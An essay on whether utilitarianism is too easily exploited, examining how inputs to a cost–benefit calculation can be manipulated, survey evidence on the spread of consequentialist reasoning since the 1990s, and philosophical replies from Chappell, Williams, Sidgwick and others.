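# Is utilitarianism too easy to exploit? Its spread since the 1990s and the case that misuse counts against it

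## Utilitarianism and the choices inside its calculations

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that brings about the greatest total well-being, counting everyone's well-being equally. Its modern form comes chiefly from the British philosophers Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), John Stuart Mill (1806–73) and Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900). Mulgan writes in *Utilitarianism* that in the early 1900s few approaches to ethics had as much sway among Western philosophers, and that it is still very influential, though less dominant. A recurring complaint is that whoever does the calculations can get almost any answer from them.

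Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong according to how good their outcomes are. Consequentialists disagree about what makes an outcome good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the deliberately absurd example of a theory on which an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. Utilitarians judge outcomes by well-being, added up across people. The slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" is slightly inaccurate, because a heavy loss to a few people can outweigh a small gain to many.

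The main rivals to utilitarianism are deontological theories, which hold that some acts are wrong even when they would lead to a better outcome. Philosophers often contrast the two with a story about a surgeon. Five patients will die without transplants, and a sixth, in hospital for routine tests, has organs that would save them all. If the surgeon can kill him in secret and the five will recover, the utilitarian calculation seems to favour the killing. This would be instrumental harm, which means harming some people in order to benefit more people. A deontologist can rule it out. Some utilitarians accept that the killing would be right in the imaginary case but deny that surgeons should do such a thing in anything close to normal circumstances. Others revise the theory so that it no longer favours the killing.

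The philosopher Wolff, in *Making the World Safe for Utilitarianism*, offers a qualified defence of the view but grants that in the right circumstances it "can justify pretty much anything you think of". For example, if the facts were so strange that slavery really did produce the most well-being, utilitarianism would require slavery. The complaint about exploitation is that even when the facts are ordinary, by choosing what to put into the calculation, people can make a harmful act look justified when it isn't.

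### A clinic or a flood wall

Suppose a town has money for one project, a clinic or a flood wall, and the council wants to decide as a utilitarian would. Before it can add up the benefits and harms, somebody has to choose which options to consider. The council could also run a bus to the hospital in the next town, or pay the riverside households to move. Wolff points out that the alternatives to any course of action are potentially endless.

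The council must then decide who counts. In principle, utilitarians count everyone whose life can go well or badly. Mulgan adds that this group extends beyond humans and, if well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, includes all sentient animals. Governments usually count a narrower group. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, which British departments must follow when they propose significant spending, limits the relevant society to residents of the United Kingdom, with a few exceptions such as foreign aid. If the wall sent floodwater across a border onto foreign farms, an official following the Treasury's guidance would normally ignore the farmers' losses, which a utilitarian would have to count. Even a council that intends to include everyone must decide whose losses to investigate.

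To measure what is good for these people, someone has to pick a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. Bentham counted only pleasure and pain. Other utilitarians count the satisfaction of preferences, and some consequentialists add knowledge, friendship or freedom. If only pleasure and pain matter, the wall's benefits include relieving the fear that riverside households feel on wet nights. If preferences matter, they also include satisfying an old couple's wish to stay in their own house, even if the couple would be just as cheerful somewhere else. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart, in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973), thought that such disagreements seldom change what people should do in practice. He made an exception for a future in which people work their shifts and then spend the evening stimulating the pleasure centres of their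 brains. Two utilitarians with different ideas of happiness would give opposite advice about whether to build that society.

A utility function must also make one person's gains comparable with another's, and there is no agreed method for doing this. The council can learn what Jones prefers by asking what Jones would choose, but the answer won't show whether Jones wants the clinic more strongly than Smith wants the wall.

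The clinic would start to help within a year or so, but the wall might stand for decades before it did anything, so the comparison depends heavily on the time horizon, which is how far into the future the council counts effects. For a utilitarian, an effect matters whenever it happens, and the only reason for a cut-off is that forecasting has limits. The Treasury prescribes 60 years for infrastructure and new buildings, 30 for the refurbishment of existing buildings, and 10 for regulations and most other proposals. The council would therefore count 60 years of benefits from a purpose-built clinic, but only 30 if the same doctors worked in a refurbished library.

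Within the horizon, analysts usually apply a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they mark down later costs and benefits. A utilitarian can accept some of the reasons for this. Later effects are less certain, and if people will be richer in fifty years, an extra pound will do less for them. The disputed part is pure time preference, which marks down later well-being only because it is later. Most utilitarian philosophers reject it, according to Mulgan. HM Treasury's February supplement, *Discounting* (2026), sets a standard rate of 3.5 per cent for the first 30 years. Half a percentage point of that is pure time preference, which the Treasury chose from a plausible range of zero to one. Effects on life and health get a lower rate of 1.5 per cent, on the ground that a year of life does not lose its value as incomes rise. The clinic's benefits, nearly all of them to health, would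 therefore shrink more slowly than the wall's savings on ruined carpets and wiring. The Treasury has since received an independent review of its rates, Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026).

The council also needs probabilities. Say it measures well-being in years of healthy life, and the clinic is certain to yield 360 of them. The wall yields nothing unless a great flood comes, in which case it saves 3,000. An engineer puts the chance of that flood at 10 per cent. The expected value of the wall is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up:

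0.10 × 3,000 + 0.90 × 0 = 300 years of healthy life

So the clinic scores higher. If the engineer had said 15 per cent, the wall would have scored 450, more than the clinic. The result changes at 12 per cent. The Treasury tells officials to calculate these tipping points, which it calls switching values.

Smart worried more than many of utilitarianism's critics do about how firm numbers like the engineer's are. An actuary can give a fair estimate of the chance that a man of a certain age and medical history will die within a year, but Smart thought it meaningless to put a figure on the chance of a new war. He conceded that utilitarianism would lack a secure theoretical basis until someone supplied an adequate theory of objective probability. He added that ordinary prudence has the same gap, as do deontological theories that include a duty to do good. The chance of a flood is easier to estimate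 than the chance of a war because the town has records, but it is harder to estimate than the chance of a death because the climate that produced those records is changing. The Treasury wants projects that run to 2040 or beyond to consider both 2°C and 4°C of warming.

Smart called an act "right" if it in fact turns out best, and "rational" if it is the act most likely to turn out best on the evidence the agent had. In his terms, if the flood arrives the spring after the clinic opens, we can say that the council acted rationally but did the wrong thing.

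The last step is to add up the gains. Suppose the clinic would serve a poor district and the wall a comfortable one. A classical utilitarian gives every gain the same weight, whoever receives it. Prioritarians, another kind of consequentialist, give extra weight to gains for the worse off. Others prefer the highest average well-being to the highest total, which would matter if the wall allowed the town to grow.

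The theory settles some of these choices and leaves others open. Mulgan divides a classic version into ten claims. Philosophers often treat three of them as essential: that people should promote good outcomes, that only well-being makes outcomes good, and that it does not matter when a life is lived. Utilitarians disagree about the other seven, which include the focus on pleasure, the use of totals and the use of expected value. A council could exploit that disagreement by switching from pleasure to preferences when it dislikes the result. If it commits to one version in advance, it can manipulate the result only by biasing its estimates of the facts.

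### Money and well-being

Governments rarely calculate well-being directly. They use cost–benefit analysis, which compares a policy's gains and losses in money. Wolff describes a pure form in which an analyst lists the costs and benefits of each option, quantifies them, converts the quantities into a single currency and picks the option with the greatest net benefit. Wolff calls this a "consequentialism of money". Governments apply the method more loosely in practice. British officials, for example, must also weigh effects they cannot price, and the Treasury does not let them choose a project on its benefit-cost ratio alone.

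A benefit's value in money can differ from its effect on well-being, because the usual measure of a benefit is what people would pay for it. The legal scholar Sunstein (2013) describes a woman who would lose far less welfare by giving up $600 than she would gain from the health insurance plan it would buy. He gives her as one of several cases in which willingness to pay is a poor guide to how much good something does. *Regulatory tool*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a book by Matthew Adler and Eric Posner, reports a related worry that the method counts a marginal gain to the rich the same as one to the poor, though the practical effect on the poor is much greater. In the town, riverside owners could offer large sums to protect their houses and the clinic's patients could offer little, so an analysis in pounds might favour the wall where a utilitarian would favour the clinic.

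The Regulatory Review notes that cost–benefit analysis can mimic a utilitarian sum if analysts give extra weight to money that reaches the poor, but someone must still choose the measure of well-being behind those weights. *Some Costs & Benefits of Cost-Benefit Analysis* describes the method as "a mere proxy for welfare". A distorted government analysis is therefore limited evidence against utilitarianism. The two share a structure and several inputs, including the time horizon, the discount rate and the probabilities, but an error in pricing a life or a house is a flaw only in the cost–benefit analysis.

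### What "easy to exploit" can mean

In *Galaxy brain resistance* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, asks how hard it is to abuse a style of thinking to argue for something you had already decided on other grounds. He had many styles of argument in mind, but philosophers call the charge against utilitarianism in particular the abusability objection. It holds that the theory makes it too easy to construct false justifications for harmful acts. Chappell (2023), in *The abusability objection*, considers how to guard against mistaken appeals to the greater good. The charge conflates three different things that people do.

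People making utilitarian calculations can make excuses for themselves. Smart imagines a man who has informally promised to take one job and is then offered the chance of a better-paid one. He may underestimate the harm of breaking his word and overestimate the good he could do in the better-paid job, and he may believe every step of his reasoning. This is motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered towards a conclusion the reasoner already wants. Utilitarians recognised the problem early on. Mulgan presents their insistence on impartiality as a counterweight to people's habit of believing whatever makes their duty match what they want to do.

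They also mislead others. Wolff cites a survey of studies on the yearly cost to society of one problem gambler. The estimates ranged from £373 to £35,300, and each came with detailed costings and an aggressive defence of its methods. Wolff finds it hard to avoid concluding that such figures typically support policies that their backers favoured for other reasons. He also thinks publishing the calculations offers a remedy, because outsiders can inspect them and find the bias, which they can't do with an official's unexplained judgement. This doesn't help the man with two job offers, because nobody else sees his calculation.

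People can also exploit utilitarianism by lying about the stakes to those who reason in good faith. Suppose a construction firm that wants the contract for a flood wall gives the council a study putting the chance of a flood at 15 per cent, when the records support 10. The councillors are honest and do the sum correctly, but they build the wrong thing. An interrogator who is falsely told that a bomb will kill millions unless a prisoner talks is in the same position. A person who refuses to torture whatever the stakes is safe from that lie, but not from every lie. Someone who believes firmly in rights will also act wrongly if a liar persuades her that her neighbour has violated one.

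### Criterion and decision procedure

Much of the defence of utilitarianism relies on the distinction between a criterion, which states what makes an act right, and a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to golf, where the laws of physics govern the ball's flight but golfers need not calculate forces before they swing. Most consequentialists regard overall utility as a criterion. Bentham did not expect anyone to run through his calculus "previously to every moral judgment". In Smart's example, a man who sees someone drowning jumps in without stopping to ask whether the swimmer is a dangerous criminal, because he knows that rescue is almost always right.

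*Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* says the simplest and most obvious form of the theory uses the same test for judging whether an act is right and for deciding what to do, so that people calculate expected value before each choice. Few defenders want people to decide this way. If people tend to miscalculate, a utilitarian has utilitarian reasons to tell them to follow rules, such as keeping promises and not killing patients. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, calls the view that separates the two indirect utilitarianism. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, agrees that consequentialists should recommend a decision procedure dominated by rules, but thinks it can be problematic to do so while denying that rules have any part in what makes an act right.

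The distinction lets defenders reply to the complaint about exploitation that a dishonest calculation discredits the practice of calculating but not the criterion. This reply works better for some utilitarians than for others. Smart allowed for habit and rules of thumb, but he offered the theory as a method for when people do stop to deliberate, as a council does when it has two projects and one budget. Wolff nearly reverses the usual position. He defends utilitarianism and cost–benefit analysis as decision procedures and not as moral theories, and only under conditions that may rarely, if ever, hold. Evidence that people manipulate the calculations would bear directly on his position.

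How much this should trouble a utilitarian depends partly on whether this kind of reasoning has spread since the 1990s, so that its misuse affects many people. It also depends on whether a determined person can manipulate the reasoning as far as critics say, given what the theory fixes and what other people can check. If so, it matters whether the fault lies in the theory or in those who use it.

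## Surveys and historical records of how far consequentialist reasoning has spread

Nobody has polled the public on utilitarianism at regular intervals, so the claim that it has spread since the 1990s depends on scattered records. Psychologists did few studies of utilitarian judgments before about 2000, and the first large survey of philosophers' views dates from 2009. The records show only one narrow increase, which is that younger generations seem more willing than older ones to accept killing one person to save several. Philosophers have not moved towards consequentialism, and governments were weighing costs against benefits long before the 1990s.

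### Trolley answers across generations

Most of the survey evidence comes from a thought experiment that goes back to the English philosopher Philippa Foot in 1967. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the "footbridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Psychologists usually call the choice to sacrifice the one person "utilitarian".

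The best evidence of a rise comes from three studies by Hannikainen, Machery and Cushman, reported in *Is Utilitarian Sacrifice Becoming More Morally Permissible?* (2018). In the first, they compared people of different ages at one time and found that younger people accepted utilitarian sacrifice more readily. That could mean that generations differ, or only that people become less accepting of it as they age. In the second, they asked a panel of people about several of the same dilemmas eight years after first surveying them, and overall the answers had not changed. In the third, they compared an earlier sample with a more recent one of the same ages, and the recent sample endorsed sacrifice more. They concluded that younger cohorts increasingly favour the utilitarian answer.

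The three results fit that conclusion, but they don't force it. Let A be the effect of growing a year older, C the effect of a birth date one year later, and P the effect of a calendar year passing for everybody alike. The studies then show:

- age comparison: C − A is above zero
- panel: A + P is about zero
- age-matched samples: C + P is above zero

A pure difference between generations, with A and P both at zero, satisfies all three. So does a world where generations don't differ (C is zero), people become less accepting of sacrifice as they age, and changes over time make everyone more accepting just as fast. The first explanation is simpler. Which one is true hardly matters to whether acceptance has risen, because under both, people of a given age accept the sacrifice more readily than people of that age used to.

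The Irish Times' *Would you kill one person to save five?* quotes the researchers as finding that acceptance starts to climb with people born around the 1960s and climbs faster among those born after 1990. The newspaper describes the work as covering surveys from several decades, but the decades are those in which the respondents were born. People born in the 1960s were young adults by the 1980s, so if the dating is right, the change started before the 1990s and was fastest among people who reached adulthood only from about 2008.

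Other researchers have mostly found the same age pattern. *The Consequentialist Scale*, a study of a Greek sample, reviews this work and reports that older people tend to lean towards deontology and younger people towards utilitarianism across several cultures. A few studies found the opposite. In *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior*, which compared 204 participants in four age groups, the younger adults were especially likely to call the footbridge killing impermissible. Nearly all of this research compares age groups at a single point in time, so it can't separate the effects of ageing from those of generation, which the eight-year panel helps to do.

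The largest cross-national study, published in 2020, covered 70,000 people in 42 countries. The Irish Times reports that on average 51 per cent endorsed the footbridge sacrifice, with 61 per cent in the United States, 56 per cent in Ireland and 32 per cent in China. It compares these figures with early surveys in which only about 10 per cent of people said they would push the man, and takes the gap as a sign of how far opinion has shifted. The comparison is weak because asking whether a sacrifice is morally acceptable is different from asking whether you would carry it out, and because the two sets of respondents were recruited differently.

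Small changes in method can also change the answers considerably. City, University of London's *Smartphones could be changing the way we make moral decisions, says study* reports that 33.5 per cent of people in an experiment chose to push the man when they answered on a smartphone, against 22.3 per cent on a PC. In research described in the Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice*, more people chose the sacrifice when Kusev and colleagues spelled out what would happen to the five workmen as well as to the one. A later sample that answers on phones, or reads a fuller question, could therefore look more utilitarian than an earlier one even if moral views had not changed.

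Individuals also change their answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas and repeated them about a week later. On the footbridge dilemma, 48 per cent changed their rating and 10 per cent crossed from one side of the scale to the other. These changes weaken the generational finding less than a change of device or wording would, because random shifts in individuals tend to cancel out in a group average. But they do make one trolley answer poor evidence that a particular person is a utilitarian.

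### What a trolley answer measures

A utilitarian would push the man, at least if nothing else were at stake, but so might someone with no interest in utilitarianism. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2017), Kahane, Everett and colleagues argued that the trolley research had measured only half of the theory, and the less important half. One part of their questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, measures acceptance of instrumental harm, such as the surgeon killing one patient to save five. The other part measures impartial beneficence, which means giving everyone's well-being equal weight, however distant they are.

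The Nintil blog post *A breakthrough in moral psychology* reproduces some of the items. Under instrumental harm, people say how much they agree that torturing an innocent person is permissible if it would provide the information needed to stop a bomb from killing hundreds. Under impartial beneficence, they judge whether it is wrong to keep money they don't need when they could give it to causes that help others a great deal.

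Among ordinary people, scores on impartial beneficence did little to predict scores on instrumental harm. People with more empathic concern scored higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm. More religious people also tended to score higher on impartial beneficence, while people with mild psychopathic traits tended to be more accepting of instrumental harm. The two parts were closely linked only among moral philosophers, presumably because philosophers who accept utilitarianism accept both of its implications.

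Hannikainen and colleagues had expected a generational shift because Western societies have become more secular and, on some measures, less empathic. On the Oxford scale, people with less empathy accept instrumental harm more but score lower on impartial beneficence, and less religious people also score lower on impartial beneficence. Nobody has shown that these links between individuals also hold for whole generations. If they do, the same social changes could have made people more willing to push the man but less willing to send money to strangers abroad, and it would be odd to call that a rise of utilitarianism.

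Other explanations for the trend have the same difficulty. Leiter Reports' *Generation X has more utilitarian leanings than Baby Boomers* (2022), a blog post on findings from the Geography of Philosophy project, suggests that people who grew up as market ideas triumphed might have more utilitarian intuitions. The 42-country study links differences between countries to how easily people can form new relationships. Pushing someone off a bridge is bad for your reputation, which matters more where it is hard to find new friends. If that explains differences between countries, it might also explain some of the differences between generations, and people could be answering differently because they worry less about what others think.

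Some psychologists think Kahane's criticism goes too far. Kahane argued in *Sidetracked by trolleys* that sacrificial dilemmas "tell us very little about utilitarian decision-making", because ordinary people who choose to save the five are using everyday moral ideas. Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018) replied with *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*. They used process dissociation, which compares dilemmas where harm produces a better result with dilemmas where it doesn't, to distinguish people who mind harm less from people who care about saving more lives. They also drew on the answers of 273 people with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy. According to The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, the consequentialists among them endorsed sacrificial harm more often than the deontologists and virtue ethicists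 did.

Both sides can be right, because trolley answers can reflect some concern for the greater number without showing whether a person counts a stranger's welfare equally with a friend's. They may also be a poor guide to conduct. Jarrett, in *Psychology's favourite moral thought experiment doesn't predict real-world behaviour*, describes research in which people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas failed to predict what they did in a real one.

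Charitable giving offers little evidence that impartial beneficence is common. Kahane and colleagues cite a median donation of £168 a year in the United Kingdom. Many effective altruists pledge a tenth of their income, which on a median salary would be about £2,700, or 16 times as much. Kahane and colleagues also note that none of the four most popular causes focused on the developing world, where they thought money could arguably do the most good. According to *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, a chapter on utilitarianism.net, most people prefer a charity they find emotionally appealing even when they know that another would do more good per dollar. These findings don't track change over time, so they can't rule out an increase from an even lower level.

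### Philosophers in 2009 and 2020

Professional philosophers are a better group to survey about utilitarianism, since they know what the word means. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) compared two surveys they ran eleven years apart. The first went to 99 leading departments, mostly in the English-speaking world. The second went to many more, but to measure change over time they used only a similar group of 100 departments, and they also tracked the people who answered both surveys.

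The table gives the percentage who accepted or leaned towards each answer and no other.

| Answer | Similar departments, 2009 | Similar departments, 2020 | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | 23.6 | 21.3 | 29.4 | 23.7 |
| Deontology | 25.9 | 22.5 | 22.8 | 20.8 |
| Virtue ethics | 18.2 | 18.2 | 16.0 | 18.7 |
| Trolley: switch | 68.2 | 66.2 | 74.8 | 67.4 |
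| Trolley: don't switch | 7.6 | 11.9 | 6.2 | 10.7 |

Virtue ethics, the third option, judges acts by the character they express. Across departments, support for consequentialism fell by 2.3 percentage points, but much of that is probably due to a change in the survey's format. The 2020 survey made it easier to endorse several views at once, and support for deontology fell even more. When Bourget and Chalmers measured each view against the average for the three, consequentialism had fallen by only half a point. Among people who answered both surveys, it fell by 4 points on the same measure, one of the larger changes of opinion in the survey.

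The fall in support for switching the trolley should be read more cautiously, because the 2020 survey added a footbridge question that some respondents answered before the trolley one. Among philosophers who would not push the man, 83.6 per cent would pull the switch if they had answered the trolley question first, but only 67.1 per cent would if they had just answered the footbridge question. That gap is much bigger than the change over eleven years, so the new question may account for some or all of the apparent fall. Bourget and Chalmers found no significant order effect between the footbridge question and the one about ethical theories.

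In the full 2020 survey, which allowed several answers, 30.6 per cent favoured consequentialism, 32.1 per cent deontology and 37.0 per cent virtue ethics. The share of utilitarians must be smaller than 30.6 per cent, because consequentialism is broader than utilitarianism. When asked whether one ought to push the man, 22 per cent said yes and 56 per cent said no.

About a quarter of the philosophers invited to the second survey completed it, and they were not a random sample. Bourget and Chalmers warn that some shifts may reflect who replied rather than changes in opinion. The surveys also begin only in 2009, so consequentialism may have gained support in the 1990s and then stopped. They are still evidence against a steady rise continuing to the present, at least among academic philosophers.

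### Moral words in books

Word counts go back further than surveys. In *Twentieth Century Morality* (2019), Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam tracked how often 304 moral terms appeared in English-language books scanned by Google, from 1900 to 2007. Words about harm, suffering and care rose sharply after about 1980. General moral words such as "good" and "evil" also recovered after 1980, following decades of decline, and so did words about purity, which has no special place in utilitarian ethics. The pattern looks more like a revival of moral language in general than a spread of the utilitarian concern with suffering.

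Even a perfect count of words and phrases would not settle how far consequentialist reasoning has spread. A book that denounces killing "for the greater good" adds as much to the total as one that defends it. "Utility" may mean well-being, an electricity company or a piece of software. Deontologists also write about harm, usually to say that people have a right not to suffer it. A count can also miss consequentialist reasoning, since a government economist can complete a cost–benefit analysis without using any moral words.

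### Governments, television and effective altruism

The spread of consequentialist reasoning is easier to trace in institutions. In September 1993 President Clinton signed Executive Order 12866, which told United States agencies to assess the costs and benefits of significant regulations and to regulate only if the benefits justified the costs. That same year, the World Bank's annual development report popularised the disability-adjusted life year, which measures disease in years of healthy life lost. In 1999 Britain set up the National Institute for Clinical Excellence, now known as NICE, which began to judge treatments for the health service partly by how much health they produced for the money spent, under fixed rules about what to count.

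The US government was weighing costs against benefits well before 1993. Clinton's order that year replaced one that President Reagan had signed in 1981, which already required agencies to show that a rule's benefits outweighed its costs. The Flood Control Act of 1936 allowed federal flood works if the benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceeded the costs. Health economists were using quality-adjusted life years, the measure NICE relies on, in the 1970s. In the 1990s, officials applied this kind of reasoning to a wider range of decisions, especially in health.

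Officials could adopt these methods without becoming utilitarians. The first version of the disability-adjusted life year gave more weight to a year in young adulthood than to one in infancy or old age, and it discounted future years at 3 per cent. Someone who thought everyone's well-being counted equally would have objected to the age weights. Researchers brought the measure closer to the utilitarian ideal when they dropped both features from the global disease estimates for 2010, seventeen years after it was introduced.

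The trolley problem has become famous. The Association for Psychological Science's *Does the Trolley Problem Have a Problem?* calls it a mainstay of research in one branch of psychology, and the NBC comedy *The Good Place* devoted an episode to it. Since 2016, visitors to a website called Moral Machine have faced similar choices about driverless cars. Many more people can now describe a utilitarian argument than could in 1990, but they don't necessarily accept it, and teachers often use the footbridge case to show students why they might not.

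Effective altruism is the strongest evidence that the other half of utilitarianism, its impartial ideal, has also spread. The movement tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the best ways of helping others. Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, launched Giving What We Can in 2009, and its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charities they believe to be highly effective. The name "effective altruism" followed in 2011. By 2017, Kahane and colleagues were describing a global movement inspired by the impartial ideal, with the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer as a leading advocate. The movement lost a major donor and much of its reputation when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, but it survived, and by 2025 more than 10,000 people had taken the pledge.

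Ten thousand people is a lot for a philosophical idea but very few for a change in public morality. People can also sign the pledge without being utilitarians. A deontologist who believes in a duty to help strangers can sign it and still refuse to kill one person to save several others. The movement's influence comes more from wealthy donors and the foundations they support than from the number of people in it, which is partly why it attracts so much attention.

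Kahane and colleagues describe utilitarianism as massively influential since Bentham's time, in campaigns for political liberty and against sexism as well as in arguments over euthanasia, so it would be misleading to call its recent spread a "return". Utilitarians themselves, they write, "have never constituted more than a tiny minority". They also quote Pope John Paul II, who was already warning in the mid-1990s that utilitarianism produced a civilisation in which people are used as things are used.

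"Greater visibility" therefore fits most of the record better than "rise" or "return". The public has become familiar with the arguments and more parts of government use the calculations, while the share of philosophers who accept the theory has stayed flat or fallen slightly. "Rise" seems right only for the growing acceptance of instrumental harm among younger generations. This change is limited, but it bears directly on the abusability objection, because false appeals to the greater good work best on people who are already willing to accept harm for its sake.

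## Philosophical argument: does being easy to misuse count against an ethical theory?

The abusability objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. By reasoning as utilitarians do, people can support nearly any conclusion.
2. They use that freedom to justify harmful acts.
3. A morality open to such use is worse for it.
4. So utilitarianism is worse for it.

Mathematics can test the first premise, and experiments and records bear on the second. The third is philosophical, and it is hard to assess without knowing what "worse" means. Critics might mean that utilitarianism is false, that it fails by its own standard, that no society could adopt it openly, or that its arguments carry no information. Misuse is a reason to distrust utilitarian arguments for doing harm, and it may be a reason for a society not to teach people to reason that way, but it is not a reason to think the theory false.

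### Misuse and truth

Chappell's main reply is that people can misuse a true claim. Fraudsters misuse statistics, but nobody concludes that arithmetic is mistaken. Chappell also has a more general argument. Suppose an evil demon will torture everyone for eternity unless we let it brainwash us into holding false moral views. On any sensible theory, including the true one, we ought to agree, even though we would then stop believing that theory. Philosophers usually think that the basic moral theory, whichever it is, holds in all possible circumstances, so it would still be true in the demon's world. Bad results from believing a theory, including those from misuse, therefore can't show that it is false.

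The argument assumes that people discover morality. Those who think that people construct it, as a set of rules for living together, can reply that rules which liars easily exploit are bad rules, just as a tax code full of loopholes is a bad one. Smart would find this reply hard to dismiss. In his book with Williams, he gave up trying to prove utilitarianism and treated its basic principles as expressions of generalised benevolence, an attitude he hoped his readers shared. If the theory is an attitude, benevolent people deciding whether to spread it must consider what will happen when others take it up.

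In chapter 2 of *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill answered a similar complaint, that nobody has time to calculate the consequences of each choice. He wrote that any ethical standard works badly if we suppose "universal idiocy to be conjoined with it", and that people need not work out afresh which kinds of act do harm, because they have had the whole past of the human species in which to learn this. His answer works well against that complaint but is weaker against the complaint about misuse, because neither the man tempted by a better-paid job nor the firm that exaggerates the risk of a flood is an idiot.

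Misuse would count against the truth of utilitarianism if it exposed a contradiction, with the theory both approving and condemning the same act on the same facts and the same account of well-being. But people who abuse the theory usually change the assumed facts or the account of well-being, and how much they can justify by changing the account can be worked out mathematically.

### Failing by its own standard

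Utilitarians can't dismiss misuse altogether, because they judge everything by its effects, including the spread of utilitarianism. If believing in utilitarianism led people to do more harm than good, a utilitarian would have a reason to discourage it.

*Rejecting the Publicity Condition* (Eggleston 2013) lists the usual reasons to expect this. In a society where everyone tried to maximise happiness with each act, people would spend too long calculating and would often predict wrongly. They would also make excuses, like the person Eggleston imagines who fudges a tax return to pay for a huge television, on the grounds that nobody will really suffer and the purchase will stimulate the economy. They would lose some of the benefits of friendship and promises, which depend on people not recalculating each time. Bentham thought it was self-contradictory to say that trying to do what is most useful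 is dangerous, but there is no contradiction, because people can try and fail.

Williams, in his half of Smart and Williams, described a way to exploit utilitarians without excuses or lies. A utilitarian will always take the least bad action that prevents the worst outcome, and an opponent who knows this can plan accordingly. Suppose a utilitarian government learns that a hostile neighbour may seize a dam. Occupying the dam first would cost a few lives but prevent a greater loss, so the government sends troops. The neighbour expected this and has already moved a larger force to the border, which makes a further pre-emptive step the lesser evil. Each step is justified given the one before, but the two countries end up in a war worse than anything either was trying to prevent.

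Williams concluded that people need a settled disposition to do less than the utilitarian calculation demands in such cases, even when holding back leads to worse results. He did not recommend pacifism, because he thought it would be insane to ignore consequences completely. Utilitarians can reply that his argument for this disposition is itself utilitarian. Williams agreed, and for that reason wrote that "utilitarianism's fate is to usher itself from the scene". If the best results come when few people or none accept the theory, then by its own standard the theory should disappear. He left open whether this would make utilitarianism unacceptable or would only mean that nobody ought to accept it.

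In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit called a theory self-effacing if it implies that people should believe some other theory. He separated the question of which theory we ought morally to try to believe from the question of which theory is true or best justified. Eggleston uses this distinction against a dilemma from an earlier book by Williams, who argued that it is better for people not to believe utilitarianism, whether or not it is true. If it is true, disbelief is better on some plausible assumptions, and if it is false, disbelief is certainly better. Eggleston replies that "better" changes its meaning between the two cases. In the first it means that disbelief has better effects, and in the second that disbelief is correct.

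Williams's claim that the theory is self-effacing is also less certain than he thought. Venkatesh, in *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, accepts for the sake of argument that universal belief in utilitarianism would be harmful, but denies that each person should therefore reject it. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Fred Feldman, a child falls through the ice in the middle of a pond while several adults stand around the edge, all equally far away. If two of them go out, the ice will give way. But if each can see that nobody else is moving, each ought to go, even though it would be a disaster if they all did. Since utilitarians are few, one more convert might do good even if converting everyone would not.

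Venkatesh adds that people need the theory to choose their everyday rules and to change them when circumstances change. The philosopher Holly Smith had objected that people who miscalculate when choosing acts will also miscalculate when choosing rules. Venkatesh answers that people choose rules when they are calm and have time to think. This seems right about errors caused by haste or stress, but it is less convincing about motivated reasoning, because a person who wants an exception can use that time to write it into the rules.

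Venkatesh reaches the opposite conclusion about governments and other groups. A state that accepted utilitarianism would teach it to children and criticise people who departed from it, so the results would be much the same as if everyone believed it. If those results are bad, then by utilitarian standards groups probably should not accept the theory. A community could instead adopt a narrower principle, that it should live by whichever rules work best for it, without asking its members to maximise well-being in everything they do.

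Chappell thinks utilitarianism cannot fail by its own standard. If a way of deciding predictably did worse than an available alternative, utilitarianism would recommend the alternative. This is true by definition, so it offers little protection against misuse. The danger comes from people who wrongly think they are following the theory's advice, or who only pretend to follow it, and Chappell grants that both groups would remain.

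Chappell also argues that critics who say utilitarianism easily justifies atrocities may do harm themselves, by convincing some utilitarians that it does. This prediction about readers of philosophy may be right, but he offers no evidence for it. By his own argument, such harm would not show that the objection is mistaken, since a true claim can have bad effects.

So misuse can count against utilitarianism by utilitarian standards, but only as a reason to promote other rules and habits, and only if it does more harm than belief in the theory does good. A fair comparison would include harms such as false excuses and escalating conflicts, and benefits such as money given to strangers by people who would otherwise have kept it. Nobody has made that comparison, so Williams's prediction remains a plausible guess.

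### Secrecy and public morality

Sidgwick saw the problem of misuse a century before Williams. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1907), he asked when a utilitarian should allow exceptions to ordinary moral rules, and worried about the wrong people learning of them. He concluded that it may be right to do and privately recommend "what it would not be right to advocate openly", and to teach some people what it would be wrong to teach others. He thought it may even be right to do in secret what would be wrong in public. A utilitarian, in his view, might reasonably hope that ordinary people would "keep aloof from his system as a whole", because its indefinite and complex calculations were likely to lead to bad results "in their hands".

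Sidgwick, one of the theory's founders, comes close to the abusability objection here. His remedy was to limit who heard about utilitarianism rather than change the theory. He called these conclusions paradoxical and added that the case for secrecy should itself be kept secret, although he published it in a treatise that went through seven editions. He also thought that real cases would be rare, and that the paradoxes would vanish in a community of only enlightened utilitarians. He observed that when a profession relaxes a moral rule for its own members, it usually does so for their convenience and seldom for the good of the community.

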